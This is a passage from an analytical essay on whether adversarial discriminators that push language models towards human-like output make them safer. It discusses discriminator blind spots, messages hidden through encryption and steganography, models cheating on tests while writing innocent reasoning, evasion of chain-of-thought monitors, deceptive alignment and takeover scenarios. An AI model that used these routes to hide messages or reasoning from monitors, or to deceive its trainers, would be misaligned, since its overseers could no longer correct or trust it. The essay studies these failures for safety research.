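The correction fails when the answer is rare because the question is rare. Suppose one question in 10,000 leads the model to give a disastrous answer every time. Training can't make that answer more frequent, so the discriminator may never get enough examples. If the model later answers ten million questions a day, it will give the disastrous answer about 1,000 times. Developers can include more of the questions they expect to cause trouble. If such questions made up 1% of the batch, the discriminator would get about ten examples in every 1,000 answers. But this works only for questions that somebody thinks to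 include.

A failure can also consist of many differences that are each too small to notice. Yudkowsky gives the example of a simulated brain that passes tests on each small group of neurons, but whose tiny errors add up to an 80% chance of schizophrenia. Similarly, each reply in a long conversation might be very slightly more flattering than a person's. If each of 200 replies has a log ratio of −0.02, given the conversation so far, a discriminator that scores replies separately gives each one a 49.5% chance of being human. The log ratio for the whole conversation is −4, so the best estimate of the chance that the replies are human is 1.8%.

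### What a limited discriminator accepts

Even with plenty of examples, a discriminator can only learn distinctions that its network can represent. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proved in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) that a discriminator of limited size can be almost unable to tell real data from generated data with very little variety.

In a simplified version of the argument, the discriminator can use any one of a million yes-or-no tests, such as whether a text mentions a place or has more than 100 words. Suppose the generator only repeats 4,000 human texts chosen at random. There is a more than 99% chance that, on every test, the share of these texts that pass is within five percentage points of the share among all human texts. The discriminator therefore can't do much better than guess, even though people could write billions of different texts.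 Giving it a thousand times as many tests wouldn't help much, because the generator would need only about 1,400 more texts to match the human pass rates as closely on all of them.

Here the generator lacks variety even after the discriminator has learned everything it can, unlike in the mode collapse described earlier, where the discriminator eventually learns to reject the repeated output.

The theorem is less worrying for large discriminators, because the number of outputs that the proof requires is roughly proportional to the number of parameters in a neural network. For a discriminator with 7 billion parameters, that number would be far larger than the number of texts in any experiment described here. The proof therefore doesn't show that a language model with a few thousand stock answers could escape detection by a discriminator of that size, but it does show that a discriminator's failure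 to recognise a model's text is not, by itself, evidence that the text is as varied as human writing.

Again, the discriminator can detect this more easily if it judges several texts together. If the generator can only produce 4,000 different texts, a batch of 100 contains an exact repeat about 71% of the time, which would almost never happen with human texts unless they were very short.

A discriminator may also be able to judge only some qualities of an answer. Taylor et al. (2016), in a list of open research problems for AI alignment, point out that an answering system trained with a discriminator that can judge grammar but not content will learn to write grammatical answers instead of correct ones. Hosking and Riedel's 2019 question generator had a similar problem, though even its grammar was poor.

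Current discriminators can assess much more than grammar, but content is still harder for them to judge than style. Desai and colleagues asked their judges who came up with a text's ideas as well as who wrote its prose. Some texts were stories that people wrote in their own words from a language model's ideas. The table shows how often each judge correctly attributed a machine's ideas to a machine. IdeaLens is a detector trained for this task.

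| Judge | Machine ideas in machine prose | Machine ideas in human prose |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89% | 98% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91% | 72% |
| IdeaLens | 84% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89% | 64% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 94% | 62% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91% | 30% |

Five of the six judges did worse when the prose was human, which suggests that they had partly inferred the source of the ideas from the style. In adversarial training, a penalty that made a model's style more human could therefore also make inhuman content harder to notice. However, the second column seems to come from only 50 texts. Claude Fable 5.2 also had no such difficulty, so stronger judges may largely solve the problem.

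### Incidental cues

A discriminator learns whatever separates its two sets of examples, whether or not the difference is important. Taylor et al. discuss a well-known parable about a classifier meant to recognise American tanks. All the pictures of American tanks are darker than the others, so the classifier learns to detect brightness instead. They also recount a story from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory had made microscope slides of different kinds of bug on different days. A classifier learned to identify the bugs very accurately, but it used the size of the bubbles in the slides.

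Machine text has many such cues. Desai and colleagues found that three of their judges could name the developer of nearly every text by a model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. They mentioned clues such as Claude's habit of putting spaces around dashes and GPT's habit of leaving out the comma before "and" in a list. A discriminator would probably learn habits like these first, as Damani and colleagues' discriminator first learned to use the length of stories.

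An easy cue can keep the discriminator from learning anything else. Suppose the spacing of dashes correctly identifies the source of 98% of texts. Learning this cue lowers the discriminator's average loss from 0.69 to about 0.10. All the other differences combined, including any dangerous ones, can then lower it by at most another 0.10.

If the model can change the habit that the discriminator relies on, the problem is temporary, because the discriminator then has to find another difference. But if the model can't change it, the discriminator can keep relying on it and gains little by learning anything more important. Every answer then gets about the same low score, and the model learns nothing because training only compares its answers with each other.

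A stronger discriminator may find cues that its developers would not expect. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, even though neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. It was much better at recognising people whose writing was probably common in its training data. If a human sample came mainly from well-known writers, a discriminator built from such a model could label their answers "human" because it recognised who wrote them. The model in training would then lose reward for not writing like one of those writers. This could happen even if the sample were perfectly fair, unlike the bias against some groups of writers described earlier, which came from who was missing from the sample.

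Developers can test whether a discriminator relies on a suspected cue by changing only that cue. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because a date in it showed it was older than large language models. Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 documents to 2026 and asked for new verdicts. For Claude Opus 5.5 and two other leading models, at most four verdicts on the prose and four on the ideas changed, no more than when they ran the same prompt twice. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a weaker model, changed 30 of its verdicts on the ideas, 29 of them to "AI". So a judge's explanation may mention a cue that had little effect on its decision, and testing the cue directly is more reliable than asking the judge. Like the search for rare failures, this test only works for cues that somebody suspects.

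Detectors can also fail on text unlike their training examples. For example, GPTZero's accuracy fell to 59% on text from a simple 1960s chatbot, while two language models identified the chatbot every time.

### Concealed messages

In the cases so far, the discriminator misses differences because it has too few examples, too little capacity or no training incentive to find them. A more fundamental objection is that changing a distribution can be far easier than detecting the change.

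Taylor et al. give the example of a system that writes novels. It could reword an existing novel, which takes little skill. To detect this, a judge would have to find the original among all the novels ever published, and might fail even if it were much more intelligent than the system. They conclude that a judge needs more than superior intelligence to oversee a system, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect.

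The clearest case is a message to someone outside, hidden in the model's output and encrypted so that only the recipient's secret key can reveal it. Without the key, the message looks like random variation. If ordinary human output has random variation of the same kind, the discriminator has no practical way to tell the model's output from a human's.

The AUROC limit does not rule out detection here. To someone with the key, outputs with messages are completely different from those without, so the TV is close to 1, and so is the limit. But the limit assumes a judge with unlimited computing time, and a real judge without the key would do no better than guessing. A low AUROC can therefore mean either that human and machine text are nearly identical or that the difference is too hard to compute.

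Houshalter expected to prevent concealment by giving the second AI more computing power than the first. A commenter under *The AI That Pretends To Be Human* replied that it would need exponentially more. Each extra bit in a secret key doubles the number of possible keys but adds very little work for the sender. If the second AI had to try every key, ten more bits would cancel out a thousandfold increase in its computing power. At a trillion keys per second, trying every 128-bit key would take about 10 billion billion years. More computing power would still help against clumsy concealment that leaves statistical traces, which the argument does not cover.

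Houshalter then argued that nobody would have a good reason to exchange encrypted messages with the AI, and that the AI would give itself away by asking. The commenter answered that it would not need to ask. If its output were public, an outsider might look for hidden advice in it without any prior arrangement, and a capable AI could expect this. The commenter agreed that the discriminator makes the AI's task harder, but expected the method to contain only AIs of limited ability. Houshalter still thought this very unlikely, because the AI's output would need enough room for a message and the AI would need to know that somebody intended to look for one. But he conceded that publishing the output might be unwise and suggested showing it only to a small group.

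Restricting the readers and the length of the answers removes many opportunities for hidden messages, and an answer chosen from a short list has almost no room for one. But the discriminator offers no protection against a well-concealed message, and these precautions would work just as well without it because they limit what the AI can send and to whom.

Yudkowsky was more hopeful about detection in general, and thought that learning to notice the relevant differences was "probably easy if the agent is powerful and the difference is really important". That may be true of a brain simulation, where the errors aren't deliberately hidden, but an encrypted message doesn't become easier to detect as it becomes more important.

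The AI might not have a reason to hide a message. One comment under Houshalter's post suggested that the objection might not matter for a system that only imitates successful people, though behaviour that training neither rewards nor penalises may still be a concern. The concern is more serious when the AI is trained with a task reward, since a hidden message might help it earn that reward.

In 2017, Casey Chu, Andrey Zhmoginov and Mark Sandler reported in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* that an image system had learned to hide information for a reward. CycleGAN trains one network to turn aerial photographs into street maps and another to turn the maps back into photographs. Discriminators penalise maps and photographs that don't look real, and training also rewards the pair for recovering the original photograph. The recovered photographs contained details that didn't seem to be in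 the maps. Chu and colleagues found that the first network had learned to store these details in the maps in a form that people could hardly see, and the second had learned to read them.

Nobody designed the networks to do this. The reward for recovering the photograph was enough to produce the behavior, and the discriminator for maps did not prevent it. The finding doesn't transfer directly to language models, because an image has far more room for hidden information than a short answer does, and the two networks had trained together from the start. But some self-play systems described earlier also train two models together, one to write questions and one to answer them. If both models earned more reward when the answer was correct, the question writer would have a reason to put hints in its questions. A discriminator could miss these hints if the questions still looked human.

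## What human-likeness would and would not prevent

Suppose a discriminator could detect every difference between the model's answers and people's, including hidden messages and very rare failures. An adversarial penalty based on it would still let through some harmful answers and penalise some excellent ones, because the penalty would depend only on how often people and the model give each answer to a question, not on whether the answer is true or useful.

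### Harms that people already write

People repeat myths, flatter each other, manipulate, and confidently state wrong answers. A model that does each of these exactly as often as people do loses no reward. If 30% of people repeat a myth, a model that never repeats it could gain reward by occasionally repeating it, because the discriminator would rate those answers as almost certainly human.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to change strangers' views on British policies in text chats with a median length of 14 minutes. The strangers rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They had three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research and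 cash bonuses for success, but the AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points further. When 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, they were still 4.1 points behind.

A perfect discriminator would easily recognise these AI systems by the length of their messages, which averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. The AI also replied in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues removed both differences by instructing the AI to write about 50 words at a time and delaying each message by about 92 seconds. The AI's lead over the coached debaters then disappeared.

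This suggests that human-likeness could limit persuasion, although in the experiment a prompt and a timer imposed the limits, not a discriminator. A discriminator that receives only text couldn't enforce the delay, and the experiment doesn't show how much the delay mattered. The restricted AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters, who moved opinions 9.7 points further than a chat on a neutral topic did, compared with 4.7 points for ordinary members of the public. Using debaters' messages as the discriminator's human sample might therefore allow about twice as much persuasion as using ordinary people's.

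The penalty would not make persuasion honest either. Across the human and AI groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was inaccurate, as the share of false claims correlated at only 0.05 with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Some of the AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less so. The penalty would push both kinds towards the human level, so the more accurate models would lose reward for their accuracy.

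### Which human answers a task reward favours

A task reward makes some of these harmful answers much more common than they are among people. Suppose users rate replies to their business plans, and someone submits a weak plan. Of the replies people would write, 98% are honest and earn a task reward of 1. The other 2% are flattery, divided equally among 20 kinds. Nineteen kinds earn a reward of 2, and the twentieth, which tells the author that he alone has seen what the experts missed, earns 6.

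With the log ratio as the penalty and λ = 1, the best model replies honestly 83% of the time, uses the 19 ordinary kinds of flattery 4.4% of the time, and uses the twentieth and most effective kind 12.6% of the time. The ordinary kinds are 2.3 times as common as among people, but the twentieth is 126 times as common. The penalty helps, because with the task reward alone the model would use the twentieth kind every time. Doubling λ lowers the twentieth kind's share to 1.2%, which is still 12 times the human rate.

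The penalty is weakest for harms that are already common. At λ = 1, the penalty for always giving an answer that a fifth of people give is 1.6, compared with 9.2 for one that one person in 10,000 gives. If both answers earn the same task reward, the model will mostly give the common one. Confident errors are a likely example of a common harm, since many people are sure of themselves and wrong. If raters like firm answers and can't check them, the model can get high ratings for these errors with only a small penalty.

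Armstrong raised a less obvious problem in the discussion under *The AI That Pretends To Be Human*. If an AI can choose from enough possible answers, they will include some that a person would most naturally express in a dangerous way. For example, suppose a city asks how to reduce crime and the AI considers a billion policies. One in a million, or 1,000 policies, might be so extreme that only a fanatic would propose them. A fanatic would probably write them up as calls to violence, so the most human-like versions of those policies would be inflammatory.

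Armstrong thought this would be acceptable if the AI first found the best answer without considering how anyone would write it up, and then, as a separate step, wrote it up as a person would. The AI would then have no reason to choose a policy for its inflammatory write-up. But if one reward covers both the policy and the text's effect on readers, the AI may choose a policy because a human-like write-up of it would inflame them. A discriminator would penalise this heavily if it judged the policy and the wording together, because people rarely propose such policies, but not if it judged only the wording, given the policy.

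### Good answers that people do not give

The log ratio penalises a brilliant answer as much as an exploit if the two are equally rare among people. Suppose a mathematician would find a certain proof once in a billion attempts, and the task reward is 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise. The best model will give the proof half the time only if λ is about 0.048. At that λ, the task reward can make any answer up to a billion times as common as it is among people, including a false proof that the checker accepts. If no person could ever write the proof, the best model will not give it at any λ above zero.

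Developers could have the discriminator judge only how a proof is written and let proof-checking software judge whether it is correct. The model would not be penalized for finding a proof that people could not find. But the early proposals meant the penalty to discourage content that people would never write, and it would no longer do that. Christiano's scheme could not teach a model to find such proofs, since it was limited to tasks that the person and the system could do in the same way.

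The penalty can also discourage an unusually complete answer whose parts are all ordinary. Suppose a medicine has 12 interactions worth mentioning, and a pharmacist asked about it mentions each one 70% of the time, independently of the others. Only 1.4% of pharmacists' replies will list all 12. A model that always lists all 12 has a penalty of about 4.3 at λ = 1. The model could reduce the penalty by leaving some out.

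In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, restricting the AI to human length and speed removed its persuasive advantage but also made it less informative. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and participants' ratings of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100.

Human-likeness limits what a model writes, but not necessarily what it can work out. A reply to the online essay *GPTs are predictors not imitators* disputes much of the essay's reasoning but accepts that learning to predict internet text need not stop at human-level intelligence. For example, predicting an experiment's result from the earlier part of a scientific paper can take more skill than writing the result down, as the researchers did after running the experiment. Adversarial training requires less skill than prediction, because the generator can invent both the experiment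 and a plausible result. With either kind of training, a model may have abilities that its human-like answers don't reveal.

### When each answer is human-like but the series is not

A perfect judge of single answers can miss a pattern across many of them. Suppose human advisers each decide independently whether to recommend selling or holding a stock, and choose each option half the time. All copies of a model make this choice using the same random number, which changes every morning. Over many days the model also says "sell" half the time, so each answer has a log ratio of zero. But if a million people ask on the same day, they all get the same advice. With a million independent human advisers, the number saying "sell" would almost always be between 498,500 and 501,500.

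A discriminator that received 20 answers from the same day could detect this, since 20 independent advisers would all agree only about once in 524,000 times. However, judging answers in batches gives the discriminator fewer examples to learn from. It also makes the score less useful to the model, because each score covers many answers.

There is no human behaviour to compare with a chatbot's at the largest scale. The professional canvassers in Hackenburg and colleagues' study had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and a popular chatbot could hold that many at once. A discriminator that judged all of a chatbot's conversations together would recognise it from their number, whatever they contained. Judging each conversation separately would avoid this, but would not limit how many the chatbot held.

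The number of conversations matters because the effect of a single one fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They suggest that real-world consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI. An adversarial penalty on each conversation would not limit how often they do.

### Reasoning that looks human

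Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers use other models to monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. This monitoring only works if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually led to the answer. A discriminator would reward the reasoning for resembling human reasoning, whether or not it was faithful.

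Keeping answers human-like could make the model's reasoning less faithful. Suppose people cheat on 1% of programming tests, and one cheat in 1,000 admits it in the written working. At λ = 1, a model that always cheats without mentioning it has a penalty of about 4.6, while a model that always cheats and admits it has a penalty of about 11.5. Admitting the cheat adds more to the penalty than cheating does. If cheating earns enough task reward to outweigh the smaller penalty, the model does best to cheat and write an innocent explanation. A more accurate discriminator wouldn't fix this, because people who cheat do tend to hide it.

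OpenAI tries to keep the chain of thought hidden from the automated graders that help set rewards in training, but the graders for several models received it by mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's account of these cases. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of training attempts. Anthropic made a similar mistake in 8% of the training episodes for three of its models. OpenAI discovered its mistake with a new system that automatically detects when graders have access to the reasoning and may prevent the same mistake from happening again.

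OpenAI concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have had much effect. Access to the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the graders' scores, and a general measure of how well the models could be monitored stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research mostly agrees but points out that these tests could miss a narrow effect. For example, a model might mention a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts and lose reward only in those cases. That would be about 15 training attempts in a million (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). The model might then learn to stop mentioning the desire while its other reasoning stayed the same. The reviewer tentatively estimates a 3% chance that the training suppressed mentions of power-seeking or something similarly concerning.

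The graders weren't judging whether the reasoning sounded human, so this did not test an adversarial penalty. Such a penalty would probably do more harm, since it would apply to every training attempt and directly reward reasoning for sounding human. Damani and colleagues avoided this by giving their discriminator the model's answer without its reasoning. That is probably the better choice, though Redwood Research notes that training on answers alone can also change the reasoning.

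Monitoring written reasoning also has limits. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that models of Astra's class could evade monitors of their reasoning in tests that mostly instructed them to do so. OpenAI found no evidence that they concealed reasoning inside ordinary text. According to Fortune (2026), part of Astra's reasoning is not in natural language, which makes it harder to monitor, though several OpenAI researchers said the original news report had caused undue alarm. A discriminator that judges text can't assess reasoning that never appears as text.

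### Whether a perfect imitator would be safe

The best argument that human-likeness brings safety applies to pure imitation, where the system has no task reward. Cohen and Hutter (*AI Magazine*, November 2025) note that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who gained it would accept human extinction. A system that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and easy to distinguish from one.

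This seems right about extinction, but it leaves out many other harms, such as fraud and tyranny, that are human behaviour. A participant in the online discussion *Just Imitate Humans?* also worried that people, and therefore imitations of them, may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. An imitator running as a million copies would be in circumstances no person has faced, so the human sample couldn't show what a person would do in them.

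Critics also question whether training would produce a faithful imitator. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Krueger (2019) argues that a model trained to imitate human decisions will probably learn only an approximation of human planning. A shopkeeper might plan a few years ahead and stop once the plan is good enough. The model might learn a version of this planning without either limit, which would give it a reason to acquire resources and power. In a later comment, Krueger said he was worried about superhuman planning because a planner without human limits is presumably simpler to describe. He was unsure how serious the problem was, and noted that mistakes in imitation might be relatively harmless.

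A commenter on the post replied that a GAN addresses this problem fairly directly. The commenter argued that if the imitator would seize an AI laboratory by force and a person never would, even a simple discriminator could tell them apart. To catch subtler plans, the commenter wanted a discriminator at least as capable as the imitator, with access to the imitator's internal states. Krueger answered that he did not expect an ideal discriminator to be available in time, and was concerned with what would go wrong in practice.

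Cohen and Hutter argue that the human data already rule out Krueger's unlimited planner. People may agonise for hours over the wording of a paper, but they never take over the world first to make sure they get it right. A model that treated people as ordinary planners in most situations and perfect planners in a few would be a needlessly complicated explanation of the data. The argument is convincing where the two planners would visibly differ. In many everyday choices, such as which email to answer first, they might do the same thing, and those choices give little evidence about how the model would act if it had far more power.

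They also reject the claim that an imitator is dangerous because it can simulate a person making plans. A simulated plan to manufacture computers has no effect unless something sends the emails and spends the money. An imitator that writes a story about an AI taking over the world would write what a human author might, and no human author knows a plan that would work.

Another objection is that a system might hide its strength during a test and act differently afterwards. One forum commenter compared this to testing whether applicants for a bank job are trustworthy. The test may be useful for students from a local college, but it is almost useless if the advertisement also reached a forum for brilliant con artists, who would pass the test and rob the bank later. Another participant replied that a system that later behaved differently from a person would not be indistinguishable from one.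 Both points are correct, because a system that matches a person in every future situation is as safe as that person, but a test before release can only show that it has matched the person so far.

The test therefore helps only if training is unlikely to produce a system that behaves well just to pass. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described how reinforcement learning might produce such a system, and Cohen and Hutter consider a version of the argument that applies to systems trained to imitate people. In their version, part of the network has its own goal and knows that it is in training. That part makes the network imitate people well so that training won't change the part itself, then pursues its goal after release.

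Cohen and Hutter give two main reasons to doubt this. First, this part would have to believe that it will still exist after the next training update, and it does not need that belief to predict human actions. Second, its only useful job during training is to approve the output of another part that calculates what a person would do. A fixed "yes" would work just as well, so training should gradually remove the ability to decide anything else.

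The first reason seems weaker for language models, because their training data include many descriptions of how developers train and release such models. The second depends on the network's design, as Cohen and Hutter acknowledge. If the same parameters both calculate human behaviour and pursue the hidden goal, training may be less able to remove the goal without damaging the imitation. They still expect some pressure towards removing the goal, but say that recurrence and shared parameters complicate their argument. Fortune reports that Astra has a recurrent design, so the complication may matter in practice, although Astra is not a pure imitator.

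### Adding rewards to imitation

Cohen and Hutter defend likelihood training. Without a task reward, adversarial training has the same ideal result as likelihood training, but a language model reaches it through reinforcement learning. In *Just Imitate Humans?*, a participant suggested that the generator would have an incentive to take over the world and shut off the discriminator. The participant later withdrew the suggestion for current GANs, because the discriminator affects the generator only through its training updates. This reasoning seems right for a system that just writes short texts, but it is less clear that it holds for a capable agent that acts in the world and understands how it earns its reward.

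Once training includes a task reward, it no longer aims to make the model indistinguishable from a person. As in the four-answer example, the best model then gives highly rewarded answers more often than people do, and a perfect discriminator can detect the difference. Cohen and Hutter limit their argument to imitators, which they contrast with agents that plan over the long term and are "trained to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible". They consider such agents a serious extinction risk.

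The penalty still limits how much more often the model can do something harmful than people would, but this limit loosens quickly as λ falls. Suppose task rewards lie between 0 and 1, and people would take some catastrophic action once in a billion opportunities. At λ = 0.05, the optimal model could take it up to about a third of the time. The safety argument for pure imitation is therefore much weaker when λ is small compared with the task reward.

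The table below applies this to eight outputs. It assumes a task reward, a log-ratio penalty and a perfect discriminator that judges one question-and-answer pair at a time, including any written working. "Prevented" means the best model never gives the output. "Discouraged" means the penalty makes the output less common than under the task reward alone. "Untouched" means the output has no penalty.

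| Output | Effect of the penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A meaningless string that a faulty grader marks correct | Prevented | No person would write it, so no finite task reward is enough |
| A correct proof that no person could find | Prevented | Its probability among people is also zero, and the penalty ignores its value |
| The most effective kind of flattery, which people use in 0.1% of replies | Discouraged | The penalty grows as the model uses it more, but a high task reward can still make it common |
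| A reply listing all 12 of a medicine's interactions | Discouraged | People mention each one often, but rarely all 12 together |
| A program that cheats on its tests, with an innocent explanation | Discouraged | People seldom cheat, but admitting the cheat would cost the model even more |
| A common myth, repeated as often as people repeat it | Untouched | The log ratio is zero, and the penalty does not depend on truth |
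| A short, misleading argument of a kind that debaters in the human sample use equally often | Untouched | Neither its wording nor its frequency differs from the human sample |
| The same advice to sell a share, given to a million people on one day | Untouched | Each answer is as common as among people, and the discriminator never compares them |
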